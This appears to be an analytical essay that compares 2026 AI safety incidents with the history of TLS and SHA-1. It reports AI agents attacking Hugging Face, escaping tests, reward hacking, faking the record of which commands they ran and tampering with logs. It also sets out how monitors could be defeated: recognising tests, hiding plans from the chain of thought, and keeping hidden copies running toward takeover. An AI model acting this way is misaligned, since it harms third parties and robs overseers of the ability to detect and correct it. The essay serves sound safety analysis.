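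NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had improved in one respect by becoming less likely to give up on hard tasks. But OpenAI identified persistence on apparently impossible tasks as one cause of the July attack. A developer who measured only how often a model finished its work could therefore count this persistence as progress and miss the growing danger.

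Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says that Anthropic and Meta had reported escapes similar to OpenAI's during internal tests. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions during its own hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What made repair possible for TLS

TLS could improve through failure because users could recover from most attacks, researchers published the flaws, and browsers and servers could be updated. These conditions hold to differing degrees for AI developers.

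A faulty AI model can be easier to replace than a faulty cryptographic protocol. A company that runs a model only on its own computers can switch it off in days, whereas SSL 2.0 was still running on some websites more than twenty years after its release. But the company must be willing to accept the delay while its competitors carry on. Condon reports that after the September incidents President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

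So far, victims have mostly been able to recover. The July attack did no major damage to Hugging Face or its customers, but 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* points out that the agents might have chosen a hospital, a bank or a government agency with weaker security. They chose Hugging Face because they thought it might hold useful information about their test, not because it could withstand an attack.

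Openness is harder than it was for TLS. OpenAI published a detailed timeline and let three outside researchers work at its offices for a total of six days. They read transcripts of what the agents had done, but their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, although the researchers said they had disclosed every removal that was important to their conclusions. Anyone can check a SHA-1 collision in seconds, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat this experiment, because the company has good reason to keep the model from outsiders.

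That makes it hard to judge whether a repair addresses the cause. METR has called for independent investigators to find out which training produced a model's misbehaviour and whether the planned fix would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* says a full investigation could take weeks or months. By then a company may have replaced the model.

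OpenAI says that training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, and that this may have made the model more likely to cheat in July. It now rewards models for stopping when a task is broken, staying within their permissions and distrusting instructions from unauthorised agents. These changes seem sensible, but they are closer to the patches for TLS 1.2 than to the redesign in TLS 1.3, where the IETF removed the constructions that kept failing. AI developers can't simply remove the pursuit of reward, because reinforcement learning relies on it to make a model capable.

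### Is there a price that falls in public?

People who used SHA-1 could follow published estimates of the cost of an attack for fifteen years. Alignment has several possible substitutes, but a system that hides its aims could defeat most of them:

| Possible measure | What it showed in 2026 | How a system could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| How often a model breaks rules during training | Rates rose during a training run that contributed to the model behind the July attack | By breaking them only where nobody is monitoring |
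| How often it deceives people in tests | GPT-6.1 Astra did so more than its predecessor | By recognising the tests |
| How much misbehaviour monitors can detect from its chain of thought | The share fell for GPT-6 Astra | By leaving its plans out of the text |
| How long skilled people need to find a way past the monitors | Two people found several weaknesses in three weeks | By finding a way past them sooner than people can |

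OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them and shared information without permission as training went on. This rise is the closest parallel to what happened with SHA-1. OpenAI could in principle have plotted the trend before July, but it calculated the rates afterwards, using a monitor adjusted to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved in the attack. A warning measure is much less useful if people learn what to count only after the accident.

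Even a well-chosen rate can mislead if the system conceals some of its behaviour:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − share hidden)

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1 per cent of its tasks and hides none of these cases, so the measured rate is also 1 per cent. If its successor breaks the rule in 3 per cent of tasks but hides nine cases out of ten, the measured rate falls to 0.3 per cent. The developer sees a 70 per cent improvement even though the true rate has tripled. The people studying SHA-1 didn't face this problem, because a hash function can't hide its weaknesses.

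The July agents had begun trying to conceal their actions. At least 20 per cent of those Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of what they had done. In about 7 per cent of transcripts, an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. These attempts were small, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they were meant to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. The agents did not tamper with their chains of thought, so the investigators could still read what they were trying to do.

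The time people need to defeat the monitors is probably the best of these measures, because it doesn't require the model to reveal anything about its aims. Like bits of security, it measures the work an attacker must do. But the three-week figure comes from one small team and one version of OpenAI's system, and a capable model might need far less time. Companies could make the measure more useful by repeating the exercise with comparable teams for every major model and publishing the results, including failed attempts.

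### What nobody can recall

Developers can repair a model only while they control every copy of it. If a company publishes a model's weights, or somebody steals them, the company can't recall them, just as the victim of a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack can't recall the encrypted messages that were copied.

Even inside OpenAI, shutting down every copy took time. The company thought it had finished on 23 July, but six days later it found another version from the same family still in use and shut that down too. It also stopped work on models derived from the one mainly responsible. Nobody could have done this if the weights had been openly published. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

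A stolen model can be more dangerous than recorded encrypted traffic because it can act immediately, while the traffic is useless until someone can decrypt it. The model may become less dangerous with time, though, because defenders can fix the flaws it can exploit, and they have no similar way to make a decrypted secret private again.

A model could also get out of reach without leaving the company's computers. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes how agents might keep a hidden group of copies running on a developer's machines. They could interfere with the monitors, recruit newer models and gain influence as the company handed more of its work to AI. The company might then be unable to correct the models running on its own machines, which makes this the closest modern version of Yudkowsky's lost probe.

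Cotra, one of the investigators of the July attack, wrote in August that leading agents would probably be able to set up such a hidden group within six months. She also felt that the attack was more than halfway from the simple cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Both are personal judgements, and there is no scale for measuring the second. Kraus notes that companies could make this kind of takeover harder by protecting weights better and using other AI systems to watch for signs of scheming.

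### Contained, or not yet resisting?

On an optimistic reading, the failures of 2026 were survivable and people learned from them. Developers saw simple cheating before they saw a coordinated attack, which fits Kraus's expectation of intermediate steps better than it fits a sudden break. OpenAI let a test continue after an alert in June, but by September it was willing to cancel a major release because of test results. Some of the July agents refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing, so their training hadn't failed completely.

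Yudkowsky's side can answer that these systems weren't seriously trying to resist correction. Cotra says the agents were "really not trying very hard to be sneaky", because they were concerned with fooling a scorer. Yet hundreds of them attacked another company for days, and OpenAI took more than a week to find out, even though the agents were openly discussing the attack on its own server. OpenAI therefore can't count on noticing an attack that agents try to hide.

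The known incidents support Kraus's view that serious failures can come before a fatal one, and Yudkowsky and Soares's view that people respond slowly. They are weaker evidence about whether any system has already resisted correction, because a system that succeeded would be missing from the record, just as a secret attack on AES would be.
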